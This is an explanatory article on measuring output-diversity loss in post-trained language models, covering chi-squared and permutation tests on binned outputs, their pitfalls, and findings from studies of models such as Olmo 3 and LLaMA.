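# Binned chi-squared tests for output diversity loss in aligned language models, and why they fail in high dimensions

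## What does it mean for an aligned model to lose diversity?

Diversity loss means that a language model gives less varied answers to the same prompt after its developers have trained it to follow instructions and suit human preferences. Researchers call severe cases diversity collapse or mode collapse. One classical way to look for diversity loss is to collect answers from the model before and after this training, sort them into bins, and compare the two histograms with Pearson's chi-squared test. Whether this works depends on what has become less varied, and therefore on how the model produces an answer.

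A language model reads a prompt as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A sampling routine picks one token at random with those probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the next position, and the cycle repeats until the routine picks a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer $y$, with tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, given a prompt $x$, is the product of the probabilities along the way:

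$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

A prompt therefore fixes one probability distribution over token sequences, and each answer is a draw from that distribution. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) bases a whole method on this point. Two answers are independent draws as long as each starts from the same prompt in a fresh conversation. Ten answers inside one conversation are not independent, because each later answer is conditioned on the earlier ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible sequences of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish with a probability of practically zero. Diversity depends on how the probability is spread over the rest.

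A setting called the temperature, $T$, sharpens or flattens the model's distribution over the next token. The sampling routine raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1, they have roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5, and 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the routine always takes the most probable token, so every run gives the same answer. The routine rescales separately at each token, so, as Ansari points out, one cannot get the new probability of a whole answer by rescaling its old one. Many systems also discard improbable tokens before sampling. Any comparison of two models needs the same settings for both, or it will partly measure the settings. For this reason, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse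 in post-training?*, sampled every model at temperature 0.6, although the developers of their base model recommend 1.0.

### From base model to aligned model

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token across a huge body of text, which produces a base model. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, because its training text contains both kinds of document. Developers then post-train the base model to produce the aligned model.

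Post-training has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on prompts paired with good answers. Preference tuning uses judgements of which of several answers is better. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a second model, the reward model, to the judgements and then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains the language model directly on the judged pairs. Many recent models finish with a stage of reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answer, for instance by running code against tests. Olmo 3, the open model family that Karouzos and colleagues studied, has versions that went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning in that order.

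A small calculation shows why preference tuning might narrow a model's output distribution. The usual objective, as set out by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, is to maximise the reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting away from the supervised model. The optimal distribution multiplies the old probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and 60% of judges prefer the first. A standard reward model fitted to those judgements gives the first answer a lead of $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.405$. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value Kirk and colleagues used, the odds in its favour become $e^{0.405/0.05}$, or about 3,300 to 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves a result of this kind for both RLHF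 and DPO, and concludes that they vastly overrepresent the majority's preference. Real training may not reach the optimum, so the figure of 3,300 shows the direction of the effect but does not predict its size.

The loss of diversity is easiest to see when a model picks random numbers. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 30, the base version of Google's small Gemma 3 4B model spreads its probability fairly evenly, while the tuned version answers 17 more than 99% of the time, according to Ansari's computation.

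The term "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks, a type of image generator that sometimes learned to produce only a few of the kinds of picture in its training data. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a November 2022 forum post from the AI safety company Conjecture, popularised the term for language models. The post compared OpenAI's base model davinci with a tuned relative, text-davinci-002. When asked "are bugs real?", the tuned model gave almost the same noncommittal reply every time, often with more than 99% of the probability on a single next token. Tuning does not seem to have merely lowered the effective temperature, because raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent before the replies became usefully varied.

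The post originally named RLHF as the cause in its title, but now opens with a correction: OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples, not RLHF. A reply on the forum, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, reported more collapse in this supervised model than in RLHF models. Kirk and colleagues trained their own summarisation models from one base model, so they could compare the stages directly. They found the opposite ordering, with less variety after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found strong convergence already after supervised fine-tuning, and traces of it in base models under certain prompts. Since no single stage seems to be solely responsible, "diversity loss" is best used to mean the change across post-training as a whole.

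### Variety of what?

Kirk and colleagues distinguish variety among answers to one prompt from variety across prompts. To measure the first, they drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts, scored the variety within each set of 16, and averaged the scores. To measure the second, they took one answer per prompt and scored the variety of the pooled answers. A model that gives one fixed, sensible answer to each question has no variety within prompts but plenty across them. The 2022 post describes a model that lost variety across prompts. Researchers at OpenAI had accidentally over-trained it to produce text with positive sentiment, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the opening. The simplest form of the histogram comparison looks at answers to one prompt.

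Responses can also differ in wording but not in meaning. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) asked crowdworkers for sets of replies to someone asking what they had missed in the first 20 minutes. One set included "Pretty much everything", "Nothing, really" and "Why do you even care?" Another included "Not much", "It was pretty dull" and "Very little, it was uneventful". Few words recur within either set, but the replies in the second all mean the same thing. Human raters easily told such sets apart, while measures that count distinct runs of words did poorly.

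This distinction matters for aligned models because Karouzos and colleagues found that the models' wording stayed varied, or even grew more varied, while the meanings converged. Sorting answers by topic could reveal this narrowing, which sorting by exact wording might miss entirely.

It is also unclear whether temperature affects variety in form and variety in meaning equally. Tevet and Berant concluded that it mostly changes form. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found no systematic effect on style and suggested that the noticeable effect is on meaning. These conclusions are hard to reconcile as they stand, though the two studies measured different things. Tevet and Berant measured overlap in wording among answers to the same prompt, while the benchmark measured broad features of register.

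### When the loss is a loss

A user who dislikes a chatbot's story idea can ask for another, but this helps only if the second idea differs from the first. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) worry in *Artificial Hivemind* that people who keep reading similar outputs will come to think more alike over time. According to the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), chatbots also expose their users to a much narrower range of knowledge than a basic web search does. Because this finding compares chatbots with search engines, it does not isolate the effect of post-training.

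Loss of diversity also threatens the use of models to simulate survey respondents. A social scientist who asks a model a thousand times to answer as a randomly chosen voter needs the spread of opinion as well as the most common view. *Generative AI mode collapse* lists the ability to simulate diverse populations among the abilities that tuning harms.

Diversity also matters for hard problems with checkable answers, where a common strategy is to sample many attempts and keep one that passes. If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. If tuning moves nearly all the probability onto one wrong answer and the success rate per attempt drops to 0.1%, that chance falls to about 5%. Tuning usually raises the average success rate of a single attempt, but the average can hide problems where the rate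 falls. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning reduced the number of different answers even on questions the model had not yet solved, where the reduction cannot have come from converging on the right answer.

In other cases, losing diversity is an improvement. In TWiT.tv's *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026), the presenter asked ChatGPT in five fresh chats for a text message cancelling dinner, and got five very similar messages, two of them identical. When asked five times for the capital of Australia, it answered Canberra each time. The anecdote is far too small to measure anything, but nobody would want more varied answers to the second question. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) argues more generally that variation is an error where the aim is factual accuracy or safety, and a merit where the aim is creative work or fair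 representation of different groups. One request can involve several of these aims. For example, a question about managing severe chronic pain calls for a range of treatments and for consistent facts about dosage.

For tasks with checkable answers, researchers can try to separate a loss of varied mistakes from a narrowing among correct answers. Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among all the answers, then among only the correct ones. The second measurement excludes variety that comes from different mistakes, so any fall that remains is a narrowing among correct answers. They found both effects, in proportions that varied by task. Essays and stories have no answer key, so separating the effects there requires someone to judge quality.

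### Null hypothesis, p-value and power

Two batches of answers from the same model will give slightly different histograms by chance. A difference between the histograms from before and after alignment therefore means little until we know how large a difference chance alone would produce. Statisticians use a hypothesis test to judge whether the observed difference is too large to plausibly be due to chance.

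In an example from the economics site Econlib, a researcher who suspects that a coin is biased flips it six times and will call it unfair only if all six flips match. The null hypothesis, the claim of no effect, is that the coin is fair. A fair coin gives six heads or six tails in 2 of the 64 equally likely sequences, so the rule's false-positive rate, the chance of calling a fair coin unfair, is about 3%. Researchers commonly choose rules that keep this rate at or below 5%.

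The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair, six heads in six flips has a p-value of 2/64, or 0.03, because six tails would have been just as extreme. The probability that the coin is fair also depends on how common biased coins are, which the p-value doesn't take into account. Suppose a bag holds 1,000 coins, of which 990 are fair and 10 land heads three times in four. If we flip each coin six times, about 31 fair coins and 2 biased ones will produce six matching flips. Nearly all the coins with a p-value of 0.03 are therefore fair, rather than 3% of them.

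The test detected only 2 of the 10 biased coins because it has low power. Reinhart (2015), in *Statistics Done Wrong*, defines power as the probability that a study will distinguish an effect of a certain size from pure luck. A coin that lands heads three times in four gives six matching flips about 18% of the time, so the test misses the bias about 82% of the time. A nonsignificant result from such a test is very weak evidence that the coin is fair.

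Power depends on the size of the effect and the amount of data. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, a test of whether the coin is fair, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%, has a power of about 5% with 10 flips, 46% with 100, and very nearly 100% with 1,000.

For language models, bins replace the two sides of the coin, and there are two unknown distributions to compare. The null hypothesis is that each bin has the same probability under the base model and the aligned model. The data are independent answers to one prompt, perhaps a few hundred from each model. If the prompt asks for a random integer from 1 to 30, each integer is a bin, and every bin can fill up. If it asks for a 500-word story, someone has to choose the bins, and there are more possible stories than anyone could sample. Can comparing histograms of samples from before and after tuning detect the loss of diversity?

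## How does a chi-squared test compare two histograms of outputs?

Suppose a researcher samples 200 short stories from a base model and 200 from the aligned model, using the same prompt and sampling settings, and sorts each story into one of four bins by its main theme. The bin counts are 60, 50, 50 and 40 for the base model and 120, 40, 30 and 10 for the aligned model. Pearson's chi-squared test of homogeneity compares these counts with the ones we would expect if both models had the same distribution over the bins.

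Those shared probabilities are unknown, so the researcher estimates them from the two samples combined. Of the 400 stories, 180 are about family, which gives a pooled proportion of 0.45. Each model wrote 200 stories, so each should have produced about 90 family stories if the null hypothesis is true.

| | Family | Adventure | Mystery | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 200 |
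| Aligned model | 120 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 200 |
| Both models | 180 | 90 | 80 | 50 | 400 |
| Pooled proportion | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Expected count for each model | 90 | 45 | 40 | 25 | 200 |
| Contribution to the statistic | 20 | 1.1 | 5 | 18 | 44.1 |

The test statistic adds up the gaps between the observed counts $O_{ij}$ and the expected counts $E_{ij}$, where $i$ is the model and $j$ the bin:

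$$X^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \frac{(O_{ij}-E_{ij})^2}{E_{ij}}$$

Squaring the differences stops excesses and shortfalls from cancelling out. Dividing by the expected count puts the bins on a common scale, because a gap of 10 stories matters much more when we expected 4 than when we expected 4,000. In the family bin, each model's count is 30 away from the expected 90, so each model contributes $30^2/90 = 10$ and the bin contributes 20. The total over all four bins is 44.1.

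The p-value depends on the statistic's degrees of freedom, the number of counts that can still vary once the totals are known. Two samples and $k$ bins give $k-1$ degrees of freedom. Here there are three, because given the row and column totals, any three counts in the base model's row determine the other five in the table. If the null hypothesis is true, a statistic with 3 degrees of freedom averages about 3 and exceeds 7.8 only 5% of the time. The probability that it reaches 44.1 is about 1.4 in a billion, so chance is not a credible explanation for the difference.

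Statisticians took two decades to agree on the test's degrees of freedom. Karl Pearson introduced the statistic in 1900, but he and others calculated p-values for tables of this kind as if nearly every cell could vary freely. Fisher (1922), in *On the Interpretation of χ2 from Contingency Tables*, corrected this by showing that a table with two rows and $k$ columns has $k-1$ degrees of freedom. The correction can change the test's conclusion. With four bins, a statistic of 10 has a p-value of 0.02 on the correct 3 degrees of freedom, but 0.19 on the 7 used under the old practice.

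A tiny p-value does not mean that the difference is large. Fisher (1925) stressed in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* that the same degree of difference can be significant in a large sample and insignificant in a small one. If each model had written only 20 stories, with the same proportions in each bin, the statistic would have been 4.4 and the p-value 0.22.

### One sample or two

*On the criterion that a given system of deviations from the probable* (Pearson, 1900) presents a goodness-of-fit test, which compares one sample with probabilities known in advance. In one example, someone had thrown twelve dice 26,306 times and recorded how many showed a 5 or a 6 each time. Pearson could calculate the expected frequencies for fair dice, so he needed no second sample. The statistic came to 43.9 over 13 groups, and Pearson put the odds against such a result from fair dice at 62,499 to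 1.

A researcher can use a goodness-of-fit test on a language model when they can compute the base model's bin probabilities directly, as Ansari did for integers from 1 to 30. There are too many possible stories about families to add up their probabilities, so the researcher has to estimate the base model's share of family stories from a sample, which has chance variation of its own.

A common mistake is to treat the base sample as the true distribution. In the example, using 60, 50, 50 and 40 as the expected counts for the aligned model would give a statistic of 92.5 instead of 44.1. When the two samples are the same size, the error roughly doubles the statistic, even if the models are identical. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, calculates the effect for a related statistic that follows the same distribution in large samples.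 With five categories, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 31.5%. The mistake matters less when the base sample is much larger than the aligned sample, because the base proportions are then close to the true probabilities.

### Where the chi-squared distribution comes from

The p-value relies on the fact that counts are approximately normal when they are large. To see how, let $\hat p_j$ and $\hat q_j$ be the proportions of the two samples in bin $j$, and $n$ and $m$ the sample sizes. Suppose that the null hypothesis is true and that both models have probability $p_j$ of landing in the bin. Define a scaled difference for each bin:

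$$Z_j = \sqrt{\frac{nm}{n+m}}\;\frac{\hat p_j-\hat q_j}{\sqrt{p_j}}$$

$X^2$ is the sum of the $Z_j^2$, with the pooled proportion in place of the unknown $p_j$. This substitution makes almost no difference in large samples. Each $Z_j$ has mean zero and variance $1-p_j$, and is approximately normal by the central limit theorem.

The $Z_j$ are not independent, because a sample with more than its share in one bin must have less in the others. Since each set of proportions adds up to 1, the sum of $\sqrt{p_j}\,Z_j$ is always zero, so the point $(Z_1,\dots,Z_k)$ has no component in the direction $(\sqrt{p_1},\dots,\sqrt{p_k})$. If we rotate the axes so that one lies along this direction, the coordinate on that axis is always zero, and the other $k-1$ coordinates are independent standard normal variables. Rotation does not change the distance from the origin, so $X^2$ is approximately the sum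 of the squares of these $k-1$ variables, which by definition has a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. Van Wingerde (2025), in *High-dimensional Pearson's chi-squared test*, carries out the same steps in full for the goodness-of-fit test.

### How many outputs does a bin need?

Small counts are far from normally distributed. Suppose the two samples are the same size and a bin holds two outputs in total. The bin contributes 0 to the statistic if each model produced one of the outputs, and 2 if the same model produced both. A bin that holds ten outputs can contribute 0, 0.4, 1.6, 3.6, 6.4 or 10, which is still coarse but much closer to a continuous distribution.

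*The Tale of Cochran's Rule* (Kroonenberg and Verbeek, 2018) uses an invented medical example to show how the chi-squared approximation can fail in small samples. Twelve patients with a rare disease had one of two operations or none, and six survived. The statistic is 6.0 on 2 degrees of freedom, and the chi-squared distribution gives a p-value of 0.0498, just significant at the 5% level. But with so few patients, one can list every possible outcome. Of the 924 ways to choose the six survivors, 114 give a statistic of at least 6.0, so the exact p-value is 0.12.

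The usual safeguard is to require every expected count to be at least 5. Fisher was recommending this minimum by 1925, and Yates (1934) called it customary in *Contingency Tables Involving Small Numbers and the χ2 Test*. Textbooks often credit the rule to the statistician William Cochran, but his papers of 1952 and 1954 loosened it, allowing expected counts as low as 1 provided that no more than about one cell in five fell below 5. Cochran considered the chi-squared approximation accurate enough if, when it gives a p-value of 0.05, the exact value lies between 0.04 and 0.06.

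Cochran gave no basis for these numbers, so Kroonenberg and Verbeek checked them by computing exact probabilities for 1.3 million tables that satisfied the rule. For two samples and four or five bins, the exact values stayed within Cochran's limits. With three bins, they ranged more widely, mostly between 0.03 and 0.07, and Kroonenberg and Verbeek recommend an exact test. With two bins, meeting even the wider limits took expected counts of about 15. A coin example from Yates shows why five is too few with two bins. Ten tosses of a fair coin have expected counts of five heads and five tails. The chi-squared distribution gives a probability of 0.06 for a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2, but the true probability is 0.11.

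These checks treat both the row totals and the column totals as fixed. A researcher who compares two models fixes only the row totals, which are the numbers of outputs from each model, and Kroonenberg and Verbeek think an exact test is rarely necessary in that case. In the story example the smallest expected count is 25, so the approximation is safe under any version of the rule. With equal samples, a bin with a low expected count for one model has the same low expected count for the other, so Cochran's looser version allows one sparse bin in five, and none when there are only four bins.

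Researchers traditionally merge sparse bins, as Fisher did with the rare values at either end of a distribution. How much information this loses depends on which bins they merge. Merging the mystery stories with the "other" stories barely weakens the result above. The statistic falls to 40.3 on 2 degrees of freedom, and the p-value is still under 2 in a billion. Merging "family" with "other" loses far more information, because the aligned model wrote more "family" stories and fewer "other" stories, and the two changes partly cancel. The statistic drops to 10.0 and the p-value rises to 0.007.

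### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test avoids the approximation altogether. If both models have the same distribution over the bins, then the label saying which model wrote a story carries no information about its bin. The researcher can therefore shuffle the 400 labels at random, recount the two rows and compute the statistic again. Repeating this several thousand times shows how large the statistic gets by chance with these particular stories. If $b$ of $B$ shuffles give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the p-value is

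$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

The added 1s count the actual labelling as one of the possible arrangements. With 9,999 shuffles the p-value can't fall below 0.0001, so a permutation test of the story example would almost certainly give 0.0001 instead of 1.4 in a billion. The gap doesn't matter for deciding whether the models differ.

This method keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level for any sample size, however small the expected counts. *Permutation Tests at Nonparametric Rates* (2021) describes this as a classic property of permutation tests, but only when the null hypothesis is that the two distributions are identical. The guarantee does not generally hold for weaker null hypotheses, such as that two different distributions are equally varied.

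Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2017), in *Hypothesis Testing for High-Dimensional Multinomials*, recommend setting thresholds by simulation when there are many categories, because the standard approximations can then fail. A correctly calibrated test can still lack power, and Pearson warned in 1900 that with a very great number of groups "our test becomes illusory".

### Choosing bins before looking

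Shuffling labels does not make a test valid if the researcher chose the bins by looking at which model wrote each output. Suppose someone reads both sets of stories, notices that lighthouses appear mostly in the aligned model's, and creates a lighthouse bin. A story might have hundreds of features, and some will differ between two samples by chance. If a researcher tries 20 unrelated ways of binning the outputs of two identical models and reports the most significant result, the chance that its p-value is below 0.05 is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

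Bins built from only one of the samples can also make identical models look different. In an extreme case, a researcher gives each distinct story from the base model its own bin and puts everything else in a bin called "other". None of the base model's stories land in "other", but nearly all of the second model's do, even if the second model is an exact copy of the first. A researcher can easily create a milder version of this problem by accident, for instance by clustering the base model's outputs and then sorting both samples into those clusters.

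The simplest protection is to fix the bins before collecting any outputs, as Ba does. If sensible bins are hard to guess in advance, the researcher can design them with one batch of outputs and run the test on a fresh batch. A third option is to build the bins from the pooled outputs, without the model labels, and then run a permutation test, which stays calibrated because shuffling the labels doesn't change the bins. The person or language model sorting the stories should not know which model wrote them.

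### When the draws are not independent

So far, each answer counted has come from a fresh conversation using the same prompt. Asking each model for twenty lists of ten story ideas also gives 200 ideas with fewer requests, but ideas in the same list influence one another.

Suppose each idea in a list has a one-in-ten chance of sharing a theme with any given other idea because of that influence, over and above coincidence. For lists of $s$ ideas and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the counts grows by a factor of

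$$1+(s-1)\rho = 1+9\times 0.1 = 1.9$$

The statistic grows by the same factor on average, which raises the false-positive rate with four bins from 5% to about 25%. If all ten ideas in a list always shared a theme, the researcher would have only 20 independent observations per model, each counted ten times, and about 85% of comparisons between identical models would come out significant.

The test can also miss real differences when a model avoids repeating itself within a list, because its ideas then spread across the bins and the counts vary less than those of independent answers. To avoid both problems, the researcher can keep one randomly chosen idea from each list, or keep every idea and shuffle the labels of whole lists.

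Pooling answers to different prompts creates a similar problem, with prompts in place of lists, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If the base model gives ten answers to each of 20 prompts, and the aligned model gives ten answers to each of 20 different prompts, the two histograms may differ only because the prompts do.

Giving both models the same prompts removes this source of false positives, provided that each prompt contributes the same share of answers to both samples. The shares can easily become unequal, for example if one model refuses some prompts and the researcher discards the refusals. Even with equal shares, pooling can hide a difference between the models. Suppose there are two prompts and two bins, and each model answers each prompt 100 times. The base model splits 50–50 on both prompts, while the aligned model splits 90–10 on the first and 10–90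 on the second. Pooled over the prompts, both models have 100 answers in each bin, so the statistic is zero. Tested separately, each prompt gives a statistic of 38.1 on 1 degree of freedom.

The solution is to stratify, which means computing the statistic from a separate table for each prompt and adding up the results. In 1915 Pearson and J. F. Tocher proposed a criterion for comparing death rates in two districts across age groups, and Fisher showed in 1922 that it is the sum of the chi-squared statistics from a separate table for each age group. If the tables are independent, the sum follows a chi-squared distribution with degrees of freedom equal to the total across the tables. The two prompts above give 76.2 on 2 degrees of freedom, which is overwhelming evidence of a difference. The bins can differ between prompts, so a story and a question about dinner can each have themes that suit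 them.

Summing the statistics across prompts can also reveal differences too small to detect on any single prompt. A statistic of 5 on 3 degrees of freedom has an unremarkable p-value of 0.17. If 50 prompts each gave a statistic of 5, the total would be 250 on 150 degrees of freedom, with a p-value below one in a million.

With only a handful of answers to each prompt, the expected counts are too small for the chi-squared distribution to be reliable, and adding up many tables does not fix this. The researcher can instead shuffle the model labels separately within each prompt and recompute the total each time. *Conditional Independence Testing for Discrete Distributions* (2023) studies tests of this kind, which check whether two variables (here, the model and the bin) are unrelated once a third (the prompt) is held constant. The paper's permutation tests keep the false-positive rate at the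 chosen level for any sample size.

A significant total means the models differ on at least one prompt in the set. To draw a conclusion about prompts in general, the researcher needs a representative sample of prompts and must treat each prompt, not each answer, as one observation.

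## How much diversity do models lose, and by what measures?

Researchers usually measure diversity loss by comparing scores rather than histograms. They sample a few answers to each of several hundred prompts, give each set of answers a single diversity score, and compare the average scores before and after a stage of post-training. In one open family of models, a score based on meaning fell by almost two thirds between the base model and the finished models, while a score based on wording often rose.

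### Summaries of Reddit posts

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues published an early controlled comparison of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model after supervised fine-tuning and after RLHF. They left out the base model, so the comparison cannot show how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed. The main task was to summarise Reddit posts, and they scored each set of 16 summaries for variety of wording, meaning and logical content.

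For wording, they counted distinct n-grams. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens, and a set of summaries with more different runs counts as more varied. Long texts repeat common runs more than short ones do, so Kirk and colleagues used a corrected score called expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD). If the pooled summaries contain $T$ runs of length $n$, of which $U$ are different, and the vocabulary has $V$ entries, then

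$$\mathrm{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left[1-(1-1/V)^T\right]}$$

The denominator is the expected number of distinct entries in $T$ uniformly random draws from the vocabulary. The final score averages over sequences of one to five tokens.

For meaning, they used embeddings. A separate model turns each text into a vector of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For $K$ outputs with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_K$, the embedding distance is one minus the average cosine over all pairs:

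$$D = 1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

For logical content, a classifier classified a sentence from one summary as implying, contradicting, or being neutral toward a sentence from another. The entailment-based score rises with more contradictions and fewer implications. In the version Karouzos and colleagues later used, it is near 0 if all the answers imply one another, 1 if they are logically neutral, and above 1 if contradictions outweigh implications.

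The RLHF model scored much lower than the supervised model on diversity of wording and meaning among summaries of the same post, but the two did not differ meaningfully on diversity of logical content. The gaps in wording and meaning were much smaller among summaries of different posts. The same pattern appeared in five sizes of another model, OPT.

Kirk and colleagues also used the reward model only as a filter, drawing 16 summaries of each post from the supervised model and keeping the one with the highest reward. Across posts, the selected summaries were at least as varied in wording and meaning as the supervised model's ordinary output. So selecting for high reward does not by itself explain why the RLHF model's summaries of different posts resembled one another, and something about the training must have contributed.

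In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024) measured diversity at each step of a typical fine-tuning pipeline. They separated the spread of a model's next-token predictions from the variety of its finished outputs, and found that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based tuning affected the two differently. The two measures can diverge because a model can spread probability over many next words and still produce much the same story every time.

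### Following one model through post-training

Karouzos and colleagues could include the base model in their April 2026 study because the developers of Olmo 3 released a checkpoint, or saved copy, after every stage of post-training. The study covers the base model and 12 other checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters. Three belong to the Think line, which writes out its reasoning before answering. Its supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million reasoning traces, all generated by two other models. Three more belong to the Instruct line, which answers directly and was trained on a wider range of sources. The remaining six, called RL-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

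Each model answered prompts from 15 tasks, including summarising, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions on contested values. Most tasks had 500 prompts, with 16 answers to each. Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning and scored only the final answers. The table shows how the average embedding distance changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining |
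|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The two full lines end with almost the same loss of diversity, but at different stages. Nearly all of Think's loss occurs at supervised fine-tuning, while Instruct loses a good deal more at DPO. Instruct's figure of 38% needs careful interpretation because its supervised fine-tuning started from the Think checkpoint, which had already lost 62%. The second round of training, on more varied data, therefore restored some of the lost variety. It's unclear whether a model that had never narrowed would have lost 38%.

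In absolute terms, the average embedding distance fell from 0.32 for the base model to 0.12 for Think and 0.11 for Instruct. Karouzos and colleagues also report the Vendi score, which turns the same similarities into an effective number of different outputs. It relies on entropy, $-\sum p_i \ln p_i$, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. The exponential of the entropy is the number of equally likely options that would have the same spread. To compute a Vendi score, one puts the cosines between all $K$ outputs into a table, divides by $K$, and finds the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which add up to 1 and so can stand in for probabilities:

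$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

Sixteen identical answers give a score of 1, and 16 completely unrelated ones give 16. Two unrelated groups, each made up of eight identical answers, give a score of 2.

The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished models. The score for stories fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, and the score for answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, ended at 1.3. Karouzos and colleagues call these numbers "effective modes", but a score of 1.8 does not mean the answers fall into roughly two groups. If every pair among 16 answers has a cosine of 0.88, the score is 1.9, even though no two answers are identical and they form no groups. The Vendi score is also not independent evidence for the fall in embedding distance, since both are computed from the same cosines.

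On story prompts, Think's wording was more varied than the base model's (EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80), but its meaning was less varied (embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20). One exception to this split was one-sentence news summaries, where EAD fell from 0.67 to 0.59 for Think and 0.48 for Instruct.

Part of the rise in EAD may also come from less repetition within stories rather than greater differences between them. EAD pools all 16 texts, so repetition within one story lowers the score, as do phrases shared between stories. Base models can fall into repetitive loops at low temperatures. In *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, three of the first ten completions of one prompt at temperature 0.3 kept repeating the same few sentences, and such loops were more frequent with the base model. Karouzos and colleagues sampled at 0.6, so their base model's low scores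 may partly reflect this kind of repetition.

Karouzos and colleagues tested whether reasoning models give similar answers because they think the question through first, by making the Think models skip the reasoning. They report that diversity did not recover, and conclude that the collapse lies in the model's weights. Most of their results support this, but the summarisation scores do not. On Reddit posts, the final Think model had an embedding distance of 0.161 with reasoning and 0.323 without it, close to the base model's 0.353. The extra variety may consist largely of bad summaries, since skipping the reasoning also made the summaries much worse on average.

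### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas?

On six tasks, a program could check the answers, so Karouzos and colleagues could measure how much of the diversity loss came from losing incorrect answers and how much came from correct answers becoming more alike. For example, if the embedding distance falls by 0.10 among all 16 answers and by 0.06 among the correct ones, 60% of the loss comes from correct answers becoming more alike.

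Narrowing among correct answers accounted for about 83% of the loss on instructions with checkable constraints, such as a required format, and for between 57% and 64% on mathematics. It accounted for 38% on MBPP but less than 10% on HumanEval, although both benchmarks ask for short Python programs. Even on HumanEval, Think's correct solutions were more alike in program structure than the base model's. A general-purpose text embedding can miss differences in program structure, so the low percentages for code may understate the narrowing.

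Losing variety can make majority voting less useful. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24% and Think's by only 0.4%. Think was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve. But among models with similar accuracy, those with more varied correct answers gained more from voting. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, voting made every model worse because the most common answer was often the misconception.

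Post-training also greatly improved quality. A language model judge preferred the stories of the finished Think and Instruct models to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety on stories, but won only about half of their comparisons with it. They also solved no more than 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt. Their 93% is therefore weak evidence that a model can be both as useful as Think and as varied as the base model.

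### How many ways can an answer continue?

All the scores so far rely on samples of finished text. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, instead used the probabilities that a model computes as it writes. They define the branching factor as

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H}{N}\right)$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the distribution over whole answers and $N$ is the answer's length in tokens. The branching factor is the effective number of ways to continue at each step. If it is 3, the model's uncertainty is the same on average as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens every time.

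Yang and colleagues estimated the branching factor from 50 outputs per prompt, using base and aligned versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. Alignment cut it by a factor of two to five overall. The reduction was largest at the beginning of an answer, where it sometimes dropped from 12 to 1.2. The branching factor also dropped quickly when a base model's answer started with a few words in the style of an aligned model. They take this as a sign that alignment steers the model towards narrow paths that already existed in the base model.

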